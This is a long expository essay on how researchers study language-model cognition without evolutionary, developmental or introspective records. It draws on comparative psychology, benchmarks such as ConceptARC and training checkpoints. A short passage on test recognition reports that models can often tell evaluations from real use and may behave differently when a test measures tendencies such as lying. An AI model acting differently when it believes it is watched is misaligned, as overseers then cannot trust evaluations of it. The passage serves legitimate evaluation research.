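# How to study the cognition of language models without an evolutionary, developmental or introspective record

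## What a science of mind usually relies on, and what is missing here

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Its developers have usually trained it further to act as an assistant. Such models hold conversations, write programs and answer questions that a person would need memory, inference and some grasp of other people to answer. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models do any of this the way people do, and about how to find out. Millière and Buckner (2026) complain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the field has no agreed way of settling its disputes.

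Language models are hard to study partly because the usual evidence is scarce. Biologists and psychologists explain a creature's mind partly by its evolution, partly by its development and, in humans, partly by introspective reports. A language model has no biological ancestors, its developers seldom let outsiders inspect its training, and its statements about itself are unreliable.

In a kind of story that psychologists have long told children, a woman finds a bag full of popcorn. The label reads "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. Asked what she thinks the bag contains, a language model correctly answers "chocolate", but this doesn't show how it produced the answer. The model may have kept track of the woman's belief separately from the facts about the bag. The story may have been in its training text, since it appears often in the psychology literature. Or the model may have learned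 a cruder rule, such as repeating the word on the label.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how researchers tried to tell these possibilities apart in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories about false beliefs, so that GPT-4 could not rely on memory of published ones. It solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Ullman altered stories that GPT-3.5 had passed, for example by making the bag transparent so that the woman could see the popcorn. In many of the altered stories, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character were mistaken. Pi and colleagues then analysed the errors that models make on Ullman's stories and found that many occurred because the models had failed to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag.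 Many of the errors went away once the researchers spelled this out, so the problem was at least partly a failure to reason about the bag rather than about minds.

With a child the same question is easier to answer, because psychologists have more than the child's answers to go on.

### Four questions about behaviour

Nikolaas Tinbergen shared the Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Ten years earlier he had pointed out that someone who asks why an animal does something may be asking any of four questions:

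- Mechanism: what inside the animal, and what stimulus outside it, brings the behaviour about?
- Development: how did this individual come to behave so?
- Function: what does the behaviour do for survival and reproduction, so that it persists?
- Evolutionary descent: from what earlier forms did it come?

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, arrange Tinbergen's four questions in a two-by-two grid. Mechanism and development explain how an animal works, while function and descent explain why it works that way. Mechanism and function concern the animal as it is now, and the other two concern its history. In their example, fully understanding a bird's song requires explaining it both by what the bird learned and by what its species inherited. Taborsky (2014) thinks the four questions have stayed influential partly because people misread Tinbergen's article. They are still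 useful because they help researchers avoid mistaking an answer to one question for an answer to another.

The mechanism of a mind is usually what researchers most want to know and can least observe. The evolutionary, developmental and introspective records give them indirect evidence about it.

Evolutionary history shows which traits relatives share and what those traits were once for. The human hand evolved from the fin of a bony fish, and its internal structure still reflects that origin, although its function has changed. Similarly, when a chimpanzee and a child behave alike in a test, their common ancestry gives some reason to suspect that they share the mechanisms behind the behaviour. Crows and their relatives may also keep track of what others know, to a limited extent, but their last common ancestor with humans lived over 300 million years ago, so similar behaviour is much weaker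 evidence of similar mechanisms.

Development shows the order in which abilities appear, and therefore which of them can exist without the others. Children begin to pass false-belief tests at around four to six. Well before that, they can remember where an object was and say where it is now. If a three-year-old gets both of these right but still expects a character who didn't see the object move to look in its new location, this shows that remembering the story and reasoning about a mistaken belief are separate abilities. The order also rules out some explanations, because an ability cannot depend on one that appears later.

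Self-report can reveal how people reached an answer when their behaviour does not. Two adults may both answer "chocolate", one because she worked it out and the other because she remembers the test from a psychology lecture. If asked, each can explain how she got her answer.

### How far people can be trusted about themselves

People have less introspective access to their own minds than they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played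 a part.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people find reasons for their responses by consulting a general theory of what causes such responses, much as an onlooker would. They gave students a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had added to the effect. Students who had read the version without it predicted almost exactly the influence that the others reported. Since people who never had the experience could give nearly the same report, the report probably does not come from introspection.

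Even when people correctly report what caused their behavior, they may just have picked a plausible cause that happened to be the true one. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them credited his hint. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

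Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than their subjects'. They also held that reports will be accurate when the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible. Others rated introspection higher. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, placed Nisbett and Wilson at the opposite pole of the debate from Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports as data.

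The Maier result makes it hard to rely on language models' reports about their own reasoning. A model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many explanations people have given of their own conduct, and from these it has learned how an onlooker would explain behavior. It could therefore give a plausible, and sometimes true, account of its own reasoning without any access to that reasoning.

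### Working with a record missing

Plenty of good research does without self-report. Animals and infants cannot describe their thoughts, so the people who study them have learned to design experiments that don't rely on such descriptions, partly from embarrassments such as the case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner. These researchers still have evolutionary and developmental records to draw on. An ape has known relatives and a childhood that researchers can watch. An infant belongs to a species whose adults talk, and will be able to answer questions itself in a few years.

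All three records are absent or degraded for language models, so researchers lose a check on their interpretations. When several explanations fit an animal's behaviour, a biologist can discount those that are hard to reconcile with its ancestry or with the order in which its young acquire their skills. Someone interpreting the popcorn answer has neither kind of evidence to help choose between explanations, and cannot simply ask the model.

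### How a language model is made

How much of each record survives depends on how developers build language models. These systems first split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, artificial neurons multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and pass them on. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design whose main novelty is attention. At every layer, attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, according to how relevant they are. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention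 lets the model connect "it" with "class".

A network's weights stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input, and they change with every input. If a model registers what the woman believes about the bag, it does so in its activations, while any general ability it has to work out such stories lies in its weights.

The network's output is a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones so far:

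P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining the network repeats this prediction across a corpus of often trillions of words, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. To write text, the trained network picks a likely token, appends it to the input and repeats. At this stage it is a base model, which continues passages well but follows instructions poorly.

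Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of requests with good replies, then on human judgements about which of several replies is best. For "reasoning" models, they also train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. At any point in training, they can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

We have to examine a trained model to find out what it does, because this recipe doesn't fully describe it. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from the recipe that a model only ever predicts tokens. That conclusion overlooks post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the model does.

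### How far each record is really missing

Language models have no biological ancestry. Rahwan and colleagues nevertheless describe machines as having a kind of evolutionary history, since developers reuse designs that worked and old choices persist. Early decisions about microprocessors still influence modern computing, and an algorithm may use certain features because they mattered in some early success. But models mostly inherit design. A new model usually starts pretraining from random weights and has to acquire any knowledge of beliefs anew. Some writers look for a substitute for ancestry in training itself, which they compare with natural selection. Models do resemble people, because they learned from text that people wrote. But this resemblance is poor evidence about mechanism, because imitation gives much less reason than shared ancestry to expect similar machinery behind similar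 behaviour.

Language models do have a developmental record, since every model has a training history that its developers could in principle preserve as a series of checkpoints. Researchers often lack access to it, mostly for commercial reasons. Rahwan and colleagues observed in 2019 that companies kept secret much of the code and training data behind the most widely used algorithms, and many leading language models remain closed in the same way. Some developers publish a model's final weights, and a few also publish its data and checkpoints, which allow researchers to study how abilities form. It is harder to compare this development with a child's, because a model learns from text and code instead of speech, and from far more words than any child hears. If an ability appears late in a model, we can't infer that it should also appear late in a person, or the reverse.

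Models readily give introspective reports, but both stages of training shape what they say. In pretraining, a model learns how people talk about minds, and post-training can reward it for describing itself in particular ways, whether or not they are accurate. Whether any of a model's self-reports depend on the states they describe is an open question that has to be tested by experiment. It would also be unfair to hold models to a standard of self-knowledge that the shoppers in the stocking study did not meet.

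### What researchers have instead

Despite these losses, researchers who have a model's weights also have some advantages that biologists lack. They can read every weight and activation. They can also ask a thousand exact copies the same question, each in a different wording, without any copy learning from the other trials. Testing an animal changes it slightly, which can affect how it responds to the next test.

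She can also intervene anywhere in the model. A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Finding information about grammatical number in the activations would not prove that the model uses it, so Millière and Buckner put more weight on an experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased that information and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. She can train a new model from scratch too. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, and the models still got agreement right in new sentences with many words between the two. Applying these methods to the popcorn story would mean finding the activations that encode the woman's belief, changing them and seeing whether the answer changes, or training a new model on text without such stories.

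All this requires access to a model's internals, and outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs of many commercial models. Even complete access does not amount to understanding. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make this point with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose neurons and connections biologists have mapped in full. The map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. They recommend studying what problem a system solves and what procedure it follows, as well as which parts carry out that procedure, and they think research on neural networks has focused too much on the parts.

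### Tinbergen's questions, asked of machines

In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues had already proposed a broader programme, a science of "machine behaviour" that would put Tinbergen's questions to machines of every kind, from trading algorithms to driverless cars. A behaviour's mechanism is the algorithm that produces it and the surroundings that trigger it. Its development covers the engineers' choices, the training data and whatever the machine learns from its own experience. Its function is whatever makes it persist, usually its value to the people or companies that use the machine. For example, traders copy a strategy that makes money, and a website that does not hold its users' attention may go out of business. Its evolution is its history of copying and modification. The parallel with animals is loosest here, because most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas one software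 update can change millions of cars at once.

The scheme is of limited help with the popcorn question for two reasons. First, it emphasises watching machines from outside. In Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan says that he likes the word "behaviour" because it puts the observable characteristics of machines ahead of the unobservable ones. That suits a study of how news feeds affect politics, but it suits the study of cognition less well, because the dispute there is about what produces the observable answer (Rahwan and colleagues do say that work on mechanism will need methods for interpreting networks). Second, its notion of function explains why a behaviour persists in the market, since a company may keep a model because it answers questions about people well, but this does not settle whether anything inside the model has the function of representing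 what the woman believes.

Researchers who study cognition in language models use four substitutes for the missing records. They run controlled experiments on behaviour. Where they can get checkpoints or afford to train their own models, they study training as a counterpart to child development. They search the network for the mechanisms that produce its answers. They also compare a model's reports about itself with internal states that they have measured or deliberately introduced.

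People who use all four methods can still disagree about what the results mean. They disagree about whether training can give a network's parts functions and its states meanings. Philosophers explore this problem using Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a man that forms by accident and so has no past. People also disagree about whether words such as "belief" apply to these systems and, if so, whether the network or the assistant character it plays has the belief. A third disagreement is about which methods to trust, which researchers can test by building a model with a known hidden property and seeing which methods reveal it.

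## Experiments on behaviour, borrowed from animal and infant research

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that people who study language models should copy the methods used to study babies and animals. He compared a model to an alien. A scientist who met an alien would want to know whether it has our concepts and whether it understands other minds, and developmental psychologists have long asked the same questions about children. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took up his comparison in a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. She wrote up the talk as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

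There is a strong case for borrowing these methods, because they need only inputs and outputs and so work on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot see. They also come from fields that have learned from over a century of both overestimating and underestimating their subjects' abilities. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that when a test designed for people is given to a subject that isn't a person, the subject may fail despite having the ability or pass without having it.

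### Crediting too much

Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composers of pieces of music by tapping his hoof. He was watching his questioners for small changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer and with questioners whose faces he couldn't see. Hans failed in both conditions. Pfungst also found that he couldn't suppress the changes in his own face even when he tried.

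Sending the trainer away had ruled out fraud, but Hans could still have got the answers without arithmetic in other ways. Pfungst's method was to think of one and then create a condition in which it would fail.

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed that we shouldn't explain a behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, a general rule known as Morgan's canon. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts that he was reacting to writers such as George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, who in 1882 described scorpions attempting suicide and foxes seeking revenge. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) includes the canon among its lessons for AI.

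Morgan's canon is harder to apply to language models than it looks, because it ranks mental processes by their place in evolution and development, two of the records that are missing or hard to read here. A network trained on trillions of words may recall an obscure passage more easily than it makes a short inference, or the reverse. Nothing in its ancestry shows whether memory, which we tend to think of as a lower process than inference, should be the default explanation. Researchers can still test both explanations, as Pfungst would have done.

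Even careful controls can miss an important explanation. In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet show with wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in the other a square pushed it to the bottom. Infants offered the triangle and the square almost always reached for the helper. The team checked whether infants preferred upward movement, or animate objects to inanimate ones, and found no clear preference in those controls. They concluded that babies who cannot yet talk prefer those who help others.

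Five years later, Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the circle had bounced on reaching the top in the helping scene, but had not bounced in the hindering scene. They restaged the show with bouncing in the helping scene, in the hindering scene or in both. Infants tended to choose whichever character had appeared alongside the bouncing, and they split evenly when both had. Hamlin replied in 2015 that small changes in Scarf's version might have stopped infants from seeing that the circle had a goal. A repeat of the original study by 37 laboratories, reported in 2024, tested many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

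Mitchell tells this story because such exchanges are common in psychology and rare in AI, where reviewers often dismiss repeat studies as "incremental". Hamlin's team had been conscientious but missed the bouncing that a rival group noticed, and only a much larger sample showed that the effect itself was in doubt.

### Crediting too little

Tests can hide abilities too. Object permanence is the ability to keep track of an object that has gone out of sight. In one test, a researcher puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to look behind the screen, and early studies concluded that they lacked object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues report that later researchers attributed the failures to the task, because the container distracts dogs and they track it instead of the treat.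 Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

Gibbons once seemed unable to use tools, because researchers had laid the tools on the ground. According to Asterisk, gibbons live in trees and have hands suited to swinging, which makes it hard for them to pick things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants failed a mirror self-recognition test when the mirrors were too small.

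Psychologists distinguish competence, what a subject can do, from performance, what it does on a particular test. They also ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. The container test had less construct validity than researchers supposed, because a dog's score depended partly on how much the container distracted it.

Language models, too, can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. They often make mistakes when adding large numbers, but this may be because of how the numbers are split up before the model receives them. A tokenizer may turn common numbers such as 100 and 99 into single units, so in a sum like 100100100 + 999999 the model does not receive the digits aligned by place value. Voudouris and colleagues cite work showing that accuracy rises greatly when researchers reduce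 this problem.

Someone determined to defend a theory could misuse both lessons by attributing every success to a trick and every failure to a bad test. The safeguard is that each excuse implies a prediction that can be tested. Dogs should do better on tests without a container if the container is to blame, and a horse that is reading faces should fail when he can't see any.

Mitchell condenses these lessons into six principles:

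1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a performance.
5. Consider performance and competence separately.
6. Analyse the errors, and welcome negative results.

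### Letter strings and strange alphabets

Mitchell's work with Martha Lewis on analogy problems illustrates the third principle. In one kind of problem, people are told that "abc" changes to "abd" and asked what "pqrs" should change to. Most say "pqrt", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, beat or came close to human accuracy on four sets of analogy problems, including this kind.

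Lewis and Mitchell gave people and models the same problems with made-up alphabets, which either changed the order of a few letters or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. If a reordered alphabet put "m" straight after "s", the right answer above would become "pqrm". People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse. The models did not seem to have learned "replace the last item with its successor" as a rule that applies to any sequence. Lewis and Mitchell mostly found the same pattern when they altered the number puzzles and story analogies from the 2023 study.

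Including people in the experiment was important because it tested whether the new alphabets simply made the problems harder for everyone. The comparison doesn't fully settle this, because an unfamiliar alphabet has to be kept in mind and consulted, and this extra work may be harder for a model than for a person. The models are also old now, so the result is a better guide to method than to what current systems can do.

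### Right grids, wrong rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic notions such as object, number and simple geometry. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent on one set at its highest setting, which left open whether it had used those notions.

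Mitchell's group investigated this using ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger, Yi and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). They judged by hand whether each rule was the one the designers intended, an unintended one that fit the examples, or wrong. They compared the results with rules and grids from people who had done the puzzles in an earlier study.

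In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Claude produced that rule, while Gemini produced a rule that sorts the shapes by size, breaks ties by colour number, and removes the first two. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples, but it relied on the digits that the designers had arbitrarily assigned to colours in the text version.

The figures below, all percentages, come from the condition in which models could also run Python code. People saw the puzzles as images.

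| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (text for models, images for people) | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | about 27 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | about 27 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | about 19 | 14.4 |
| People | – | 73.0 | about 7 | – |

In her talk, Mitchell gave rounded figures for this, saying that when their grid was right, models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time and people about 90 per cent. Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rules on text, but understated it on images, where all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They had trouble, for example, reading the size of a grid from a picture.

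The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. For about 19 per cent of people's correct grids, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was unclear or missing, and the 90 per cent figure seems to exclude these cases. If all of those rules had been wrong, people would have done about as badly as o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People also saw colours where the models saw digits, so they could not take Gemini's shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might do the same. They claim that a high score on the text version doesn't show humanlike abstraction, and the models' shortcuts support this whatever people would have done.

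The models also may not have used their stated rules to produce the grids. In over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked, the grid followed from the rule, even when both were wrong. But a model could find a grid by some other route and then describe a rule to fit it, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study found reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. A single stated rule is therefore poor evidence that a model has a settled way of solving a puzzle.

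### When the question gets in the way

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested for the opposite error. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability under study, like the container in the dog experiment. Lowering it leaves the part of the test that measures the ability just as hard. In an arithmetic test, for example, taking a sum out of a story lowers the demand on reading, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier.

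One of their tests concerned grammar. A researcher can show a model two sentences and ask which is more correct. The model then has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and reply with "1" or "2". Alternatively, the researcher can ask nothing and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences. The model passes if

log P(Rachelle had bought that chair) > log P(Rachelle had bought that chairs)

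Hu and Frank made the same comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. They also compared having models write out an answer with having them choose between given answers, for two kinds of reasoning. They tested one kind with trick questions such as this: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the less demanding version, choosing between answers, a model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

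In all four areas, models did worse on the more demanding version of the test. The gap was largest in models with fewer parameters or less training, just as a complicated procedure lowers a younger child's score more than an older child's. So when a small model fails a test that a large one passes, the large one may only be better at handling the procedure, not at the ability being tested.

Choosing between options is not always the purer measure, though. Hu and Frank mention work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the team had deliberately made the wrong options tempting. Researchers also can't always get a model's probabilities, because many commercial services return only text.

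### How newer models do

Newer models do much better on some of these tests, but their performance remains uneven. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the original three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. A solver who had grasped a rule should be able to apply it ten times, so this suggests that the model often had only part of the rule or couldn't apply it reliably. Flawed puzzles don't seem to explain the result, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 69 per cent of them. Qwen did well when it had to find the centre of something (83 per cent) and badly when it had to count (33 per cent) or judge whether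 things were the same or different (36 per cent). All the pretrained models in the study had openly available weights, and the best commercial systems might well score higher.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning, from 100 papers, into a common format and ran them on 50 models. They scored each model by how much of the variation in people's average answers its answers accounted for, with 1 being a perfect match. The best model scored 0.59 on experiments in text, while two random halves of the human participants scored 0.93 against each other. Newer and larger models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding. Noisy human data doesn't explain the gap, because when the team repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers scored 0.84 against the original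 participants' answers and 0.62 against Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

This measures likeness to people rather than ability, and many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. In games with a clear score, some recent models match or outperform people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeatedly against computer opponents that tried to anticipate them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect. In rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people.

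### The tests are in the training text

Unlike the infants in Hamlin's study, a language model has probably been trained on a great deal of psychology, including the classic experiments, their results and often the exact wording of the questions. Researchers call it contamination when the test items themselves were in the training data. Mitchell also warns of what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. This is harder to rule out because the exact question need not appear there.

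Mondorf and colleagues found that the language models they tested averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31 per cent on the new ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The new counting puzzles, for example, require the answer in a more awkward form than the originals do.

Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group have cleaner evidence, because they kept the puzzles the same and changed only the notation. They replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as ! and &, and gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run on the public ARC puzzles and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the standard notation through training on such puzzles. They call the experiment preliminary, and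 accuracy could also have fallen partly because symbols are harder to process than digits.

To test for contamination in another way, Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title of the paper each had come from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, but how closely it recalled a title was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may have learned an experiment's results without being able to name the paper.

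The usual remedy is to write new material. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception in language models, uses a logic task built from facts about people with invented names, so that stored knowledge can't help. Once researchers publish new material, however, it can enter the next model's training text. A generator like Mondorf and colleagues' is a better long-term answer, since anyone can use it to make fresh puzzles, though a model can still learn what puzzles of that kind are usually like.

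### Recognising a test

Adults who take part in experiments often guess what the experimenter is after, so psychologists sometimes mislead them, as Sohail and colleagues did when they told their human players that they were facing another person. Infants and horses don't know what an experiment is, but language models can often tell one from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

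Whether a model recognises a test matters more for some tests than for others. A model that recognises a new grid puzzle as a test still has to solve it. Recognition is a greater problem when a test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use. It is also a serious problem when the model can infer the answer from the type of test, as it could if it had learned that characters in stories about mislabelled bags are usually mistaken.

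A prompt can also give away what the researcher hopes to find. One experienced user of these models told Asterisk that a person's ideas about what a model is will affect everything they write to it, and therefore what it writes back. Hans's questioners gave him the same kind of help. Pfungst's remedy applies here too. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis can write the prompts, as Kosinski's assistant did with the false-belief stories. Researchers can also use fewer words. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests models on tasks based on published rodent experiments and gives them only a numerical reward as feedback.

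Analysing errors helps with both contamination and test recognition because it can reveal differences that a total score hides. A model that relies on a familiar type of story should give the usual answer even when a change in the story has made it false, whereas one that loses track of long inputs should make more mistakes as the input gets longer.

### Same behaviour, different causes

Critics of purely behavioural methods point out a more basic limit, that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Cherep and colleagues imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. Someone who looked only at the result would think both had used the same skill equally well.

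Transitive inference has caused this trouble in animal research for decades. Rane and colleagues chose it as the case study for their *Principles of animal cognition for LLM evaluations*, one of the papers Mitchell builds on. *How do we generalize?* (2021) gives the example of someone who learns that pineapples cost more than kiwifruit, and kiwifruit more than oranges, and can infer that pineapples cost more than oranges. With animals, an experimenter instead rewards choosing A over B and B over C, then offers A and C together for the first time. An animal that chooses A may have worked out the order. But choosing A has always been rewarded and choosing C never has, so the animal may just be picking the item that was rewarded more often.

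Experimenters therefore train animals on a longer series, A to E, and test them on B against D, each of which was the right choice in one training pair and the wrong choice in another. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) cites studies of transitive inference in monkeys, rats, fish and wasps. It also cites a 2001 paper by De Lillo and colleagues, who got transitive choices from a simple neural network. If a system this simple makes these choices, they are weak evidence that a wasp or a language model is reasoning explicitly about an order.

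Sohail and colleagues offer a partial answer to the critics. They modelled several possible strategies mathematically. One repeats whatever has worked, another predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves, and a third also allows for the opponent reacting to the player's moves. These strategies can reach similar totals but imply different choices from round to round, so researchers can test which best fits a player's choices. The third strategy fitted people's choices best.

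Their data also show how easily an explanation can go wrong. Three of the models earned more when the prompt asked them to predict the opponent's move before choosing, and Sohail and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about the opponent. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek predicted at chance and Gemini significantly below it, yet both still earned much more with the prompt. Groups of players that switched between options more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

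In a starker example, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, with about 18 million parameters, only on their own grid puzzles. With 24 worked examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 58 per cent of the puzzles, more than twice the share that the best language model they tested managed with three examples. Its score is little evidence of whether it has a general concept of "inside", because its training didn't include the idea outside these grids.

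Better experiments can narrow the possible explanations, and a good control can rule out even a widely accepted one. But a control can rule out only an explanation that somebody has thought of, and behavioural experiments can't distinguish two processes that give the same answers in every condition tested. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how the network came to answer as it does, or what it computes when it answers.

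## Training as a developmental record

A language model's development is easier to study than a child's in one respect. Its developers can save a checkpoint at any point in training, give every checkpoint the same test and, if they can afford it, train the model again from the start with one thing changed. Yet most researchers who look inside language models examine only the finished network.

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models change during training, calls this habit "interpretability creationism". In a 2023 article of the same name in The Gradient, she argued that if we don't consider how a system develops, we will struggle to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

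### Pleasing stories

Saphra begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The cuckoo chick evicts the nesting bird's own chicks, and she feeds it even more eagerly than she fed them. For centuries Europeans believed that the egg honoured the nesting bird by letting her show Christian hospitality. People saw that she was being tricked only when they took an evolutionary view.

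Saphra thinks researchers tell similar stories about neural networks. They find an orderly pattern in a trained model, perhaps one that matches the grammar of a sentence, and assume that the model relies on it. But the pattern may be a leftover, like the human tailbone. It may have been a stepping stone to something else, as sensing light was to the complex eye. Or it may be a side effect that does nothing, like junk DNA. Leftovers are plausible because language models change so much during training. Early on, they behave much like a table of which words tend to follow which, and they show grammatical patterns only later.

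Saphra gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as pictures of cats. Networks performed better when researchers stopped such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons' selectivity makes them seem necessary.

A model's training history can also support an explanation of what it has learned. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar internal representations. This could mean that the model has learned the structure, or only that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra is more confident of the first explanation for some models because they learn relations between nearby words first, and learn longer-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short,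 familiar phrases.

She nearly made this mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The finished models fell into distinct clusters that handled new inputs differently. The team suspected that each run had become stuck in one kind of solution, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. The team settled the question by looking at checkpoints from training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did move to the better cluster.

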